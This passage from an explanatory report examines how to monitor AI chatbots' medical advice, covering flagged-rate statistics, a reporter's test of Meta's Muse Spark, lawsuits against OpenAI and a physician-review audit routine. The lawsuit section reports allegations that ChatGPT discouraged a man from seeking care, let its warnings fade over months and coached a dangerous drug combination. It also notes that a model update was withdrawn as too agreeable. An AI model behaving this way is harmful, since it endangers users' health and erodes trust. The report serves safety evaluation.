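flagged rate = error rate × share of errors caught + (1 − error rate) × false-alarm rate

Suppose 5% of answers contain an error in both months, and the monitor raises no false alarms. If it catches 70% of the old model's errors but only 20% of the new model's, because the new ones are subtler, the flagged rate falls by 71%, from 3.5% to 1%, even though the error rate hasn't changed. False alarms can instead make the flagged rate understate an improvement. If the monitor catches every error but also wrongly flags 1% of correct answers, a fall in flags from 7% to 2%, also about 71%, means that real errors fell by 83%. OpenAI could measure the real change by having physicians check a sample of flagged and unflagged answers from each month.

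Because the monitor doesn't count omissions, shorter answers could lower the flagged rate while leaving out more warnings. Shorter answers alone probably don't explain the fall, since they would have had to shrink by more than two thirds.

A change in the mix of questions can also lower the overall rate of flagged answers. Suppose the monitor flags 20% of answers about drug doses and 1% of all others. If dose questions fell from 30% of the traffic to 5%, the overall rate would drop from 6.7% to just under 2%, which is also a fall of 71%. Such a large shift in two months is unlikely, and a developer can rule out this explanation by giving both models the same stored questions.

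A new model is a more likely explanation for the fall. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant to free users in May 2026, in the middle of the two months. If the release caused most of the fall, the fall was a single step rather than a continuing trend. The improvement is probably real, because physicians also preferred this model's answers to older models' answers, but the published figure doesn't show how many errors remain.

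### A reporter's test

Wired tried Meta's Muse Spark the week it launched, in April 2026, and reported that it gave "terrible advice". When the reporter asked how it could help, the response suggested pasting in numbers from a fitness tracker, glucose monitor or lab report, according to beSpacific's *Meta's New AI Asked for My Raw Health Data*, which reproduces the start of the article. Wired noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also let users share health data with their products.

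A reporter quickly got answers that he or she considered bad, even though more than 1,000 physicians had helped with the training data. The test doesn't show how often this happens, whether physicians would agree with the reporter, or whether the model would have done worse without the physicians' data. The invitation to paste in lab results is still a useful finding, because if a product prompts users for raw numbers, the panel needs to write questions that contain them, including results in unfamiliar units or with a missing date.

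### The lawsuits

In July 2026, Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state court in San Francisco. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) reports that Winters accuses the chatbot of practising medicine without a licence. The details below come from a Reuters story published by ARY News, *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026).

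Winters alleges that when he had recurrent dizzy spells in 2025, ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, advised him to limit his movement and stay at home. He alleges that when he asked about tenderness in his groin, it replied that this was probably not dangerous. The next day he went into hospital with a clot in the lung that nearly killed him. According to the complaint, doctors thought his lack of movement had probably caused it. He also alleges that the chatbot at first advised him to consult a professional but later stopped doing so, and that it told him to avoid the rehabilitation his doctors had recommended.

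In a separate case filed in May, the parents of a man who died of an accidental overdose allege that ChatGPT coached him to take a dangerous combination of substances. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking. In response to Winters, it said that ChatGPT is not a doctor and should never replace medical care, and that blaming chatbots for people's medical decisions oversimplifies a larger problem.

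These are one side's claims, and the reports describe no court findings on them. It is undisputed that OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update to GPT-4o because the update had made the model too agreeable, and that it retired GPT-4o in February 2026. But these facts don't show what the model told Winters, or that its agreeableness affected the advice.

Winters wants the court to make ChatGPT end a conversation when the user needs immediate medical help. This could backfire if the chatbot stops before the person understands where to go. Repeating the emergency advice and refusing to discuss alternatives seems safer.

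### What single cases can establish

A single case, if the transcript is genuine, proves that a failure is possible but not how common it is. More than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health every week, so a mistake that harmed one in a million of them would harm about 230 people a week. A handful of lawsuits could reflect a very low rate of harm, or a much higher one if most of the people harmed never find out that the advice was wrong.

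Causation is also hard to establish. A court may have to decide whether Winters would have gone to hospital sooner without the chatbot. In the Oxford trial, people tended to underestimate how urgent their scenario was, whether or not they used a chatbot.

Success stories call for the same caution. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a Kenyan clinician, credits AI Consult with catching a child's condition that she would have missed. She may be right, but the randomised trial found no clear effect on treatment failure.

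Court cases are most useful for suggesting tests. Winters alleges that the warnings disappeared over months of conversation, which a test that stops after the model's first reply can't detect. A developer can check for this before the court rules by writing long conversations in which the user keeps resisting medical care, then seeing whether its current model still recommends care on the fiftieth message.

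### A monitoring routine

The core of the routine is that physicians regularly review a model's answers to real users who have agreed to this. Suppose a model gives a million health answers in a week, and an automatic monitor flags 20,000. Physicians check a random sample of the flagged answers and another of the rest.

| Group | Answers | Physicians check | Errors found | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
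| Flagged | 20,000 | 500 | 300 | 12,000 |
| Not flagged | 980,000 | 2,000 | 20 | 9,800 |

The estimated error rate is 2.2%, and the monitor catches about 55% of the errors. Without the second row, the developer would have estimated the rate at 1.2%. The estimate in the second row is rough, because 20 errors in 2,000 answers is compatible with about 6,000 to 15,000 errors in the whole group. A large company could realistically carry out these 2,500 reviews, since OpenAI's network reviewed roughly 4,000 responses a week in the first half of 2026.

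Reviewers should read the whole conversation, mark omissions as well as false statements, and oversample the riskiest questions. Hua and colleagues cite a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, in which nearly one in five concerned personal symptoms or conditions, so physicians reviewing a purely random sample would spend most of their time on other subjects. The sample should cover ordinary chats as well as the health product, because more than 70% of ChatGPT's health conversations took place outside its separate health section during testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Health Available to US Adults on Web and iOS* (2026). Free and paying users get different models, so reviewers should calculate a separate error rate for each model.

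A small audit can miss rare but dangerous answers. If physicians check n random answers and find nothing dangerous, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Before its main study, Penda audited 100 outputs of the first AI Consult and found none unsafe, so the true rate could still have been about 3%. In the later review of 1,000 red alerts, 11 received the worst grade, unsafe and inappropriate. That review covered a newer version and only the most serious alerts, so the rates aren't comparable. But if 1.1% of outputs were unsafe, an audit of 100 would have about a one in three chance of finding none.

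Incident reports can reveal failures that a sample misses. Any member of Penda's staff can report harm or a near miss, and reviewers then ask whether the AI caused the problem, failed to prevent it, or gave a warning that nobody followed. The first study produced 12 reports in ten weeks, including one death in each group. The software had generated red alerts in both cases, but the officer without AI Consult couldn't see them, and it is unclear whether the other officer saw them. A chatbot's developer could take reports from users, emergency departments and poison centres, and sort them in the same way. It could also ask users some days later what they did and what happened, but it would probably get few replies. Tan and colleagues received 14-day follow-ups for only 95 of 866 conversations, and people in hospital may be the least likely to answer.

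The developer should decide before release what will trigger action. The numbers here are examples for a model whose normal error rate is 1%.

| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| One credible report of severe harm | A physician reviews it the same day and engineers try to reproduce it |
| The failure recurs when testers reword the question | A temporary fix at once, then new training material |
| 34 or more errors in a weekly sample of 2,000 | Investigate, and restore the previous model if the errors are dangerous |
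| A new model, feature or country | Repeat the full review before relying on old figures |

A normal week would produce about 20 errors in the sample. Chance alone would produce 34 or more only about once in seven years, but if the true error rate doubled, the count would have about an 85% chance of reaching 34 in the first week.

Some problems require fixing the product rather than retraining the model, such as Penda's slow software and the unreliable suicide helpline banner in ChatGPT Health. If users misread a correct answer, clearer wording or a different layout may help. Adding general warnings probably won't help much, since Zhou and colleagues found that they lowered trust without making people surer about when to rely on the model.

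When the model itself caused the error, the developer should remove identifying details and send the case back to the panel. For a missed clot in the lung, physicians could write 20 new conversations in which the warning signs appear in different words and at different points. They would also write the criteria for ten of these, which the developer would use for training. Other physicians would write the criteria for the remaining ten, which the developer would keep out of training to test whether the fix worked. Both sets need harmless cases that look similar, such as a groin strain after football. Otherwise, a model that sent everyone with groin pain to hospital would pass.
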